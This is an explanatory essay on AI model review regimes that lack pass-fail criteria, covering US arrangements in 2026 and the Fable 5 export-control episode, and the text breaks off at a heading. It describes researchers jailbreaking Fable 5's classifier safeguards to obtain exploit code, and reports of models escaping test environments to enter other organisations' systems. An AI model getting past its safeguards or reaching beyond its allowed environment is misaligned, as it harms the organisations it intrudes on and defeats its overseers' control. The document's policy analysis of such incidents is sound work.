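# AI model reviews that begin before their pass-fail criteria are defined

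## What is missing when a review has no pass-fail criteria?

In an AI model review, people outside the team that built an artificial intelligence system examine it, usually in the weeks before its public release. They look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. They also check whether the developer's safeguards, such as a filter on requests, stop customers from using those abilities. Government laboratories, separate teams inside the developers and hired outside firms all conduct these reviews. A standing process for conducting them is called a review regime.

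In a product review, the acceptance threshold, or pass-fail criterion, is the stated result that separates a pass from a fail. Governments and companies have started to review powerful AI models, often without stating such a criterion. Drug review, medical device review and the licensing of encryption exports in the United States began in a similar way, and their histories are long enough to show where their criteria eventually came from.

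### The parts of a review

A complete review regime has eight parts.

| Part | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Entry trigger | Which products must go through review, or which ones the reviewer asks to see |
| Tests | What the reviewers do to the product |
| Evidence standard | What kind of proof, and how much, it takes to show that a product meets the threshold |
| Acceptance threshold | Which result counts as a pass |
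| Time limit | How long the reviewers have, and what happens when the time runs out |
| Possible outcomes | What the reviewers may decide: release, release with conditions, more work, refusal |
| Legal authority | The law or contract that lets the reviewers enforce a decision |
| Appeal | Who can overturn the decision, and on what grounds |

People easily mistake the threshold for reviewing a model for the threshold for passing the review, because both can be scores on the same test. Executive Order 14409, the US order of June 2026 on advanced AI, directs agencies to determine a "threshold", but the passage that appears in IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* concerns when a model becomes a "covered frontier model". That threshold determines which models the government examines but doesn't establish which of them pass.

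### One model, with and without a threshold

Suppose a company called Larch builds a model called Heron. By law, any model that solves at least 30 of 100 screening exercises in computer intrusion must go to a government review office before release. Heron solves 41. The office sets up a simulated company network and has Heron attack it repeatedly, with Larch's safeguards switched on. Heron passes if the office can establish from its own runs, with 95 percent confidence, that Heron takes over the network in fewer than 5 percent of attempts.

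Those two numbers determine how many attempts the test needs. If Heron's true success rate were 5 percent or higher, the chance of 59 failures in a row would be at most 0.95 to the power of 59, or about 4.9 percent. So 59 is the minimum number of attempts without a takeover that would be enough.

In the first round, Heron takes over the network in 4 of 59 attempts. This is a fail, so the law requires Larch to withdraw the model or fix it. Larch adds a filter that blocks intrusion requests, and Heron succeeds in none of the office's 59 new attempts. The office approves the release on day 26 of a 30-day limit. If the office had refused, Larch could have gone to a tribunal and argued that the office had miscounted or had set up the network wrongly.

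If the 5 percent is removed and everything else stays the same, Heron still takes over the network 4 times in 59, and somebody has to decide whether that is too many. One reviewer compares Heron with a world in which no such tool exists and finds four takeovers alarming. Larch points out that a rival's model already on sale manages five, and argues that Heron makes nobody less safe. The reviewer is looking at total risk and Larch at marginal risk, the risk a product adds to what is already available, and the law no longer determines which of them matters.

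The evidence standard also stops working, though less obviously. It still requires 95 percent confidence, but it no longer specifies what takeover rate the tests must rule out. At that confidence level, showing that the rate is below 5 percent takes 59 clean attempts, while showing that it is below 1 percent takes 299. Without a target rate, nobody can say whether the office has tested enough or whether Larch is asking for a decision too soon.

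Other choices then fall to the office's discretion. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new AI institutions, lists outcomes short of refusal that a regulator could require: more tests, more safeguards or further training. Without a threshold, the office has no set point at which to stop requiring them. It can ask Larch for a second filter or a third, or let day 30 arrive and treat silence as consent. The tribunal can still check that the office followed its own steps, but it has no standard for judging the conclusion. Larch, which is already planning Heron's successor, cannot work out how much to spend on safeguards.

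### Absent, secret, vague and self-written criteria

The complaint that a review "has no criteria" can refer to four different conditions, and they call for different remedies.

In the simplest case, nobody, including the reviewers, has decided what counts as a pass. In other cases, only some of the criteria are missing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers' safety frameworks tend to address risks one at a time, while criteria for accepting the combined risk are often missing or only implicit. A model could pass on both intrusion and biology without anyone having decided whether the two risks together are acceptable.

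Criteria can also exist but be secret. The review office might apply the 5 percent figure faithfully but tell Larch only that Heron failed. The office could fix this by disclosing the figure, which it couldn't do if no criteria existed.

Published criteria may be too vague to decide a case. The proposal for new AI institutions would let regulators act when tests fail to show that a model is "acceptably safe and secure". Two honest reviewers could apply that standard to Heron's four takeovers and reach opposite conclusions.

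Finally, the party under review may write the criteria. Even if they are public and precise, Larch may have picked 5 percent because it knew Heron would score 4. Organisations commonly set their own criteria. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a risk management procedure in which an organisation measures a risk against criteria it set for itself beforehand. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's framework, under which Amazon's senior leadership reviews the safeguards evaluation as part of a "go/no-go decision". Hiring an outsider does not by itself change who wrote the criteria. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for their technical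 safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. The companies may therefore hire auditors a month before the standards are in place, and the standards will be the companies' own. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues more broadly that safety claims about AI rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce or on assessors that companies select.

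The public cannot tell a review with no criteria from one with secret criteria, because in both cases it sees a decision but no stated test. For example, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the White House finalised the US government's framework for reviewing models before release, but had not published it by 10 September. One official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but told reporters "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The legal group Protect Democracy sued for the text. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reported that the first release of documents had 132 pages, nearly all of them blanked out, so readers cannot tell whether they contain a pass mark.

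Informed outsiders have described the same gap in two ways. The government gives certain "trusted partners" early access to powerful models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says this status has no established criteria, while Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) alleges only that the government has not made its selection criteria public. Both statements are consistent with what outsiders can see.

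There is a case for some secrecy. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* reported the White House's argument that tests bearing on national security could contain classified information. A government could protect that information and still show whether pass-fail criteria exist, for example by letting a judge or a legislative committee see a document that predates the decisions made under it. Consistent outcomes over many cases would also suggest a hidden rule, but outsiders would need the test results to check for consistency, and those are often secret too.

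### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long argued about how much of a law's content to settle in advance. A rule's content is fixed before anyone acts, while a standard's content is settled when an official applies it to a case. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) illustrates the difference with water pollution. A rule lists the substances that nobody may release into the water supply, whereas a standard forbids the release of "hazardous" substances and leaves an adjudicator to decide, after a release, whether the substance was hazardous. The difference is one of degree, since a law can contain a partial list or name the factors that count.

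In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) treated the choice between the two as a problem of cost. A rule typically takes more work to create, because somebody must do the research first, while a standard tends to take more work afterwards, because everyone subject to it has to predict its meaning and the adjudicator has to determine it. People are also more likely to comply with a rule, since they can easily find out what it requires.

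The value of setting a threshold in advance therefore depends heavily on how often it will be used. Suppose that working out Heron's 5 percent threshold takes 2,000 days of expert time, that judging a model against it takes 50 days, and that judging a model without one takes 250. The threshold saves 200 days per model, so it takes ten models to recover the time spent on it. An office that expects forty models should write the rule now, but for an office that expects only three, the time saved would not justify the work. In Kaplow's example, it is best to specify in advance how dry cleaners may dispose of their fluids, because there are many small shops and each would otherwise have to study the matter. For a substance that hardly anyone uses, the effort may be wasted.

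AI models fit this scheme awkwardly. Developers release new ones every few weeks or months, which favours a rule. But a new model may have abilities that no earlier model had, so a threshold that suited the last model may be irrelevant to it. Kaplow answers this kind of worry by pointing out that a legislature or agency can revise a rule when it learns more. The prospect of revision makes a rule less valuable, but it still has some value until it is revised.

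Kaplow's argument is mainly about courts that judge past conduct, so it needs some adjustment for a review that comes before release. He says that licences are different because the official decides before the activity begins, so it may not matter whether content is fixed early or late. It still matters to Larch, which has to design Heron's safeguards months before the review office sees the model. Kaplow allows for such cases by applying his analysis wherever a later decision affects what people do beforehand.

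He also counts content as settled in advance only to the extent that the people concerned know it. A secret threshold is therefore a rule for the reviewer but close to a standard for the developer, who has to guess. The law firm Ropes & Gray noted in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that developers may not know beforehand whether their models meet the US order's classified entry trigger.

A vague standard can be a sensible choice. It takes little work to adopt when cases are few, and it can cover a danger that nobody foresaw. It can also be harder to game. Kaplow gives tax evasion as a case where more detail in advance may help people get around the law. Similarly, a developer who knew every test question could tune a model to those questions and little else. Even a vague standard limits the reasons the office can give for refusing a release, whereas with no criterion it could give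 any reason. If the law forbids release where there is "an unreasonable risk of network takeover", the office has to give a reason about network takeover, and a tribunal can reject a refusal based on Larch's politics.

### Precedent, drift and capture

If a review starts without a threshold and the reviewers keep making decisions, their approvals will end up setting some level of accepted risk. There are three rival accounts of how that happens.

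On one account, the missing criteria come from precedent, meaning earlier decisions whose reasons guide or bind later ones. The office clears Heron, explains that four takeovers in 59 were tolerable because the attacks were slow and easy to detect, and applies the same reasoning to the next model. Kaplow describes precedent as the conversion, perhaps partial, of a standard into a rule. He is not especially impressed by it, because everyone goes without guidance until the right case turns up, many precedents rest on little more information than was available at the start, and commissioning a study may teach more than one case can. If precedent were supplying the criteria, later decisions would follow the written reasons of earlier ones or explain why they depart from them. A competent outsider should be able to read the old decisions and predict the new ones. Precedent should also sometimes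 produce a result that the reviewers or their political superiors dislike.

Drift is a change in the level of risk accepted in practice that nobody openly decided on. Suppose the office clears each model if it is no more than a fifth worse than the one before. A takeover rate of 5 percent could then rise to more than 21 percent in eight steps, each of which looks small. Drift can also run towards greater strictness, for instance if reviewers keep adding tests after each scare. Kaplow remarks that under standards "change may occur implicitly", which makes outcomes harder to predict. To detect drift, an observer needs results on a test that stays the same from year to year, and must find a trend in what the office accepts that no recorded decision explains. If the office changes its tests with every model, nobody will be able to measure any drift that occurs.

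Capture means shaping criteria to serve a regulated firm or a political patron in ways that harm the public. The strongest evidence would be two models with the same test results but different review outcomes, where the difference matches the companies' influence or their standing with the government. Drafts showing that a firm's wording entered the criteria would also help, if the wording benefits the firm and harms the public. Neither a lenient threshold nor a firm's participation is enough by itself, because leniency may be correct and developers know things about their models that regulators need to learn.

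Evidence that suggests capture often does not prove it. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre had received a request to report informally to a White House office. That creates an opportunity for political influence, but it does not show that any test result or decision changed. Protect Democracy rightly argues that the public cannot tell whether decisions rest on the public interest or on favouritism while the rules stay undisclosed. For the same reason, secrecy alone cannot establish favouritism.

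The three processes can operate together. Suppose a minister telephones the review office, and the office approves Heron despite its four takeovers. The office then writes up respectable reasons for the decision, and a year later it cites them to clear a second model with five takeovers. By the sixth model the figure is ten, and the office is still citing Heron. Someone who read only the published decisions would see consistent precedent. The rising number of takeovers would appear only in the test results, and the telephone call might not be recorded anywhere.

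## Which US reviews of AI models are running without published criteria?

In December 2026 the US federal government is involved in three arrangements for reviewing powerful AI models, all voluntary for developers, and none has published pass-fail criteria. Developers lend their models to a testing centre in the Commerce Department. Under Executive Order 14409, they can also show their most capable models to the security agencies before release. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors to check their safety controls.

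### Testing at the Commerce Department

The testing centre opened under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency with no power to keep an AI model off the market.

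CAISI evaluates AI models under agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have had agreements since August 2024, and according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

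According to the announcement, the agreements are meant to let companies and government share information, prompt companies to improve their products voluntarily, and show the government what AI can do and how the United States compares with other countries. The announcement mentions no power to approve or refuse a model and no score that a model has to reach or stay below. A measurement laboratory can reasonably report results and leave the decision to somebody else, but the announcement does not identify anyone who makes decisions based on CAISI's measurements.

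Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testing these versions shows what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards, but customers get the version with the safeguards on. In the earlier example, the review office left Larch's safeguards on because the 5 percent limit applied to the product Larch meant to sell. Results from versions with weaker or no safeguards can help in deciding how strong the safeguards should be, but only after someone has said how much misuse is tolerable with them in place.

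In that example, working out a threshold became worthwhile after ten models. The figures were invented, and several of CAISI's evaluations may concern the same model. Still, CAISI has done more than forty evaluations, so it is hard to argue that there are too few to justify writing a threshold. Outsiders would also have enough cases to look for a pattern if they could read the results.

Instead, the Commerce Department removed the May announcement from its website without explanation, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*, which added that this did not necessarily mean the testing had ended. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies implemented Executive Order 14409. According to a summary of the Journal's account in Gizmodo's *White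 House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who gave the instruction, and CAISI would continue to evaluate models internally. The instruction came amid growing concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied it, telling the Journal that numerous agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda.

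*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, notes that even before the pause, the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the testing. Politicians from both parties still objected to the change. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help other researchers and the companies. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department to justify both the removal of the documents and the reported block on assessments.

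CAISI has continued to publish assessments of Chinese models. In July, it and the UK's AI Security Institute released a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI's news list on the NIST website also has entries on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June and August. The list includes no recent assessment of an American model.

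One explanation for this is that the GLM models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their numerical parameters, so an attacker would learn little from a public report that they could not find out alone. A report on an unreleased American model could reveal both a weakness and a trade secret. A less flattering explanation is that the government likes to publish the failings of foreign competitors. Budd praised CAISI for showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones. Both explanations fit the pattern, and in either case the public does not learn how much risk the government tolerates in the models it tests before release.

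Publishing a review's findings would not by itself supply a criterion. Khanna quotes the finding that Kimi K3's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development". That is plainly a bad result, but CAISI has published no minimum level of protection, so readers cannot tell how far short Kimi K3 fell or whether an American model with somewhat better safeguards would be good enough.

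### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published the full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design a review for frontier models, the most capable of their time. Its provisions correspond to the parts of a complete review regime as follows.

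| Part | Provision in the order |
|---|---|
| Entry trigger | A level of cyber capability, set by the director of the NSA, that makes a model a "covered frontier model" |
| Tests | A classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities |
| Evidence standard | None |
| Acceptance threshold | None |
| Time limit | Up to 30 days of government access before release to "other trusted partners" |
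| Possible outcomes | Designation as a covered model, and a joint choice of trusted partners |
| Legal authority | Voluntary participation; section 3 authorises no mandatory licence, preclearance or permit |
| Appeal | None; the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government |

The order uses the word "threshold" only once, in the passage on covered models that IAPP discussed. The agencies could therefore carry out every instruction in section 3 without deciding whether a particular model was fit for release. The order also does not give a value for the threshold it mentions. The Congressional Research Service points out that the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined, and the benchmarking process that supplies the definition is classified.

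The framework allows for at most 30 days of access, so a developer that offered three days would still be within the limit. An earlier draft had 90 days, according to Gizmodo. The access period comes before release to trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, rather than directly before public release. The order sets no minimum interval between those two releases, and it does not specify what the agencies should do if they find something alarming just before the access period ends.

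Participation is optional at each step. Developers "would be able to" ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it and help choose the trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service says coverage could have gaps if major developers decline, the definition of a covered model is narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

Section 3 also has a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing of new models. This limits what officials can do under section 3 but does not remove any powers they may have under other laws. According to the same congressional briefing, the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers would presumably consider this when deciding whether to volunteer.

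The missing acceptance threshold may have been a deliberate choice. Much of the order is about giving defenders a head start. It sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes, and it is meant to bring covered models to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities where appropriate. Trusted partners get early access so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. If so, a high score on the cyber benchmarks is a reason to give defenders the model quickly, and the review does not need the power to fail models.

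The review would still need a test for whether the head start had been long enough. Suppose the trusted partners use Heron to find 200 flaws in hospital software, and its makers have fixed 60 by the date Larch wants to start selling Heron. Larch could go ahead, wait for more fixes, or sell Heron with a filter that blocks intrusion requests. The order gives no way to choose among these options. A criterion such as "release when the makers have fixed the most serious flaws" would fit the review's purpose without turning it into a licensing scheme.

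The benchmarks also cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at breaking into networks but unusually good at helping someone grow a pathogen would not become a covered model. CAISSI leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons under voluntary agreements, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. But section 3 only requires consulting the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order was giving a new group the work that CAISI was already doing.

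### The framework of August 2026

The 60 days for designing the voluntary framework ended on 1 August, and the White House says it met the deadline. On 3 August an official confirmed to reporters that the framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with industry the next day, but did not describe its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House is not known to have published the text since.

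*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen 2026, Protect Democracy) reports that the framework applies to certain models whose developers do not release their code to the public. If that is right, at least some open models are exempt, even though the case for checking them before release is stronger than for models that stay on their developers' own computers. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards.

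There may be practical reasons for leaving open models out. A developer that intends to give its model to everyone has little use for a scheme about early access for selected partners. Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai are also unlikely to volunteer their models to the NSA. But without the text, outsiders can't tell whether the exemption covers all open models or depends on how capable they are.

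In August, Protect Democracy filed its Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind the scheme. On 1 September it sued the Commerce Department, the Treasury, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that takes effect before a case is decided. Marcus found that the 132 pages the government then produced revealed almost nothing except that two senior technology officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. The group's lead counsel told him in mid-September that she expected to agree a schedule for further records very soon.

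Allen argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products, and that it has no legal authority to do so. The first claim goes further than the order, which lets the government examine a model but gives it no power to block one. The framework might contain terms that the order does not, and officials might pressure companies regardless of either document, but the order's text can't establish either possibility. The claim about authority also depends on whether the government is blocking releases or only examining models. Officials hardly need a special law to examine a model that a company offers to show them, but they would probably need one to forbid its release. Publishing the framework would show whether it provides for examination alone or also for blocking releases.

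The White House defends the secrecy by saying that the tests could contain classified information, which is a good reason to withhold the tests themselves. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and one that knew the exact score that triggers a review could keep a model just below it. Publishing detailed results could also show attackers which tasks a model does well.

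The argument for secrecy is much weaker for the rest of the framework. The order classifies the benchmarking process but does not describe the framework as classified, and one official has acknowledged that the framework is unclassified. Without revealing any test questions, the White House could publish the list of participating companies and explain who makes the final decision, what happens after a bad result, and whether the government has a release threshold at all. It could keep the benchmarks and their scores in a classified annex.

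### The accord of 29 September

President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence nearly two months after the framework was finished. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Of these, Meta and Nvidia do not appear in CAISI's 2024 and May 2026 announcements of testing partners. Microsoft has a testing agreement but did not sign the accord.

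The document has two pages, one of them for signatures, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A wire story, webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), reproduces much of its wording. Each company is to set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways
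- an internal team that makes sure those controls operate as intended and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls operate as intended
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The accord allows that turning these steps into law may eventually make sense, but it creates no regulatory requirements for now. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

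The phrase "as intended" largely determines what an auditor can find, because the company decides what is intended. Suppose Larch designs its filter to stop 90 percent of intrusion requests. An auditor sends the filter 1,000 such requests and it stops 912, so the auditor can truthfully report that it operates as intended. Larch never asked the auditor whether it is acceptable for 88 requests to get through. A financial auditor is in a stronger position, because accounting rules written by somebody else determine how the company must present its figures.

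An audit of this kind can still catch serious problems. Mascellino connects the accord's language on hacking to incidents that the companies had disclosed. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta had reported incidents in which models went beyond their test environments. Presumably none of the companies intended this, so an auditor who had found the gaps beforehand could have reported them without a standard for how much risk is acceptable. The accord is much less useful for a release decision, because a model may be too dangerous to sell even if every control works as designed.

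### What the auditors will check against

The four layers had no dates for two months. On 3 December, the companies met the administration's AI task force, and the White House published a timetable. Stan (2026) sets it out in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*. By 31 December, each company is to hire the auditor, form its internal team, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for the controls in place, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance.

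An auditor who starts work on 31 December will have only the accord's general commitments, any controls the company already has, and the new roadmap to work from in the first month. A roadmap can show whether a control is late, but not whether it will be good enough once it is in place.

This gap may matter less than it appears to. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so an auditor could spend January reading documents and planning tests, then apply the minimum standards in February. The larger problem is that the standards will be internal. The reported timetable leaves open whether the six companies will share one set or each write their own, and it includes no promise to publish them. Under the accord, the auditors report to the board committee, and the reported wording does not require their findings to be made public.

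The auditors' task is also somewhat unclear. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as writing that the companies would "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". If "monitor model safety" applies to the auditor, the job is wider than the one in the accord, because monitoring a model's safety requires some idea of what counts as safe. Stan's version of the timetable applies the phrase only to the internal team. The companies and their auditors will have to settle the point in their contracts.

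### Criteria that may still come

The task force could still produce firmer criteria. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that it adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle rapid AI development. Counted from that day, the period ends on 12 February 2027. The task force has commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and the control of models and accountability for them. The last two would extend federal attention well beyond the cyber benchmarks of Executive Order 14409. The report could recommend a release threshold, though a report on risks need not include one.

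Meanwhile, NIST is writing guidance on how to test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft on running automated tests of language models, with comments due by 31 March 2026. In another document, NIST argues that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their results. A newer draft, open for comment until 22 February 2027, covers measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using AI. Such guidance could fill in two of the missing parts of a review, the tests and the evidence standard. It could help the office in the Heron example decide how to count takeovers and how many attempts to run, but someone would still have to choose the 5 percent threshold.

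## How were the first contested models cleared?

In June 2026, while agencies were still designing the framework under Executive Order 14409, the US government restricted the newest models of two companies. It lifted its controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after 18 days. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public 13 days after a limited launch that the White House had requested. The government has published no test that any of these models passed, so outsiders must infer the standard from what officials restricted, what they asked for, and what had changed by the time they lifted the restrictions.

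### Fable 5 before the letter

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public, with safeguards meant to stop customers from using its most dangerous abilities.

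The main safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the ones that look harmful. Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this extra blocking a safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak is a technique that gets past a model's safeguards, and Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak only obtains answers within the safety margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them.

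Before Fable 5 was released, outside testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The testers included the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. CEPA, a think tank, later described Fable 5 as a model "reviewed and cleared by the government before launch". Anthropic's account supports the claim that the government reviewed the model, but mentions no decision to clear it.

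Then researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified software flaws for them and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) says that US officials heard of similar results from several other companies. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took his concerns to the White House.

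Accounts of what followed differ. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). CNAS says, more mildly, that Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a potential narrow jailbreak. These accounts are compatible, since a company might well decline to withdraw a product because it had seen so little evidence.

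### The letter of 12 June

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times republished its report as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Until further notice, Anthropic would need a Commerce Department licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties for disobedience and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

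Lutnick had used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually controls exports through published lists and rules, which any company can check to see whether it needs a licence for a given product, destination or use. BIS uses an "is informed" letter to tell one company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that normally come before a new rule. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

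The procedure also involves fewer officials. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but BIS does not need their formal sign-off to send an "is informed" letter. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through an interagency review or needed one, according to S&P Global (2026).

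An "is informed" letter supplies two of the eight parts of a review, legal authority and an entry trigger. Executive Order 14409 lacks legal authority. The letter's trigger is crude, since it only names a company and its products. Lutnick's letter explained how Anthropic could apply for a licence, but it gave no reason for the restriction, so Anthropic could not tell what an application would have to prove.

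Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds that Lutnick cited. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items at risk of reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The second ground suggests that officials feared foreign spies would use the models to break into computers. But the letter also covered citizens of allied countries, and according to Harvard Law Review, it did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

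Mayer Brown, a law firm, questions whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. In opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote access to cloud software as not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would probably be unnecessary if BIS already had that power. A company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the directive struck down. Rozenshtein, a law professor, found the legal framework plausible on its face but called the directive a "standardless export letter".

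### Two readings of one demonstration

Anthropic mainly argued that Amazon's jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of those flaws. Larch made the same kind of argument, from marginal risk, when it pointed to a rival's product already on sale.

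Anthropic also objected to the general rule that the order seemed to imply, that a narrow jailbreak is enough to recall a model. It wrote that this standard "would essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". That is hard to dispute if, as Anthropic believes, every safeguard in the industry is open to some narrow jailbreak, because no model could then stay on sale.

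The government's side described a more serious problem. Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Kessler told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether BIS had done that analysis itself, he said that CAISI, the department's testing centre, was responsible for assessments. The Commerce Department is not known to have published an evaluation.

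The two sides may have disagreed less about what Fable 5 had done than about what it showed. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by the output it produced, but an official could focus on the safeguards it bypassed and worry that the next attempt would reach abilities that no other model has. It would not reassure that official that Haiku 4.5 could do the same work, because Haiku 4.5 has no worse abilities behind its safeguards. Anthropic answers that this jailbreak had only entered the safety margin and that such narrow techniques do not give access to the other abilities the safeguards block. Reviewers could check that by trying to extend the technique to harder tasks. If they did so in June, the results are not public.

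### What had changed by 30 June

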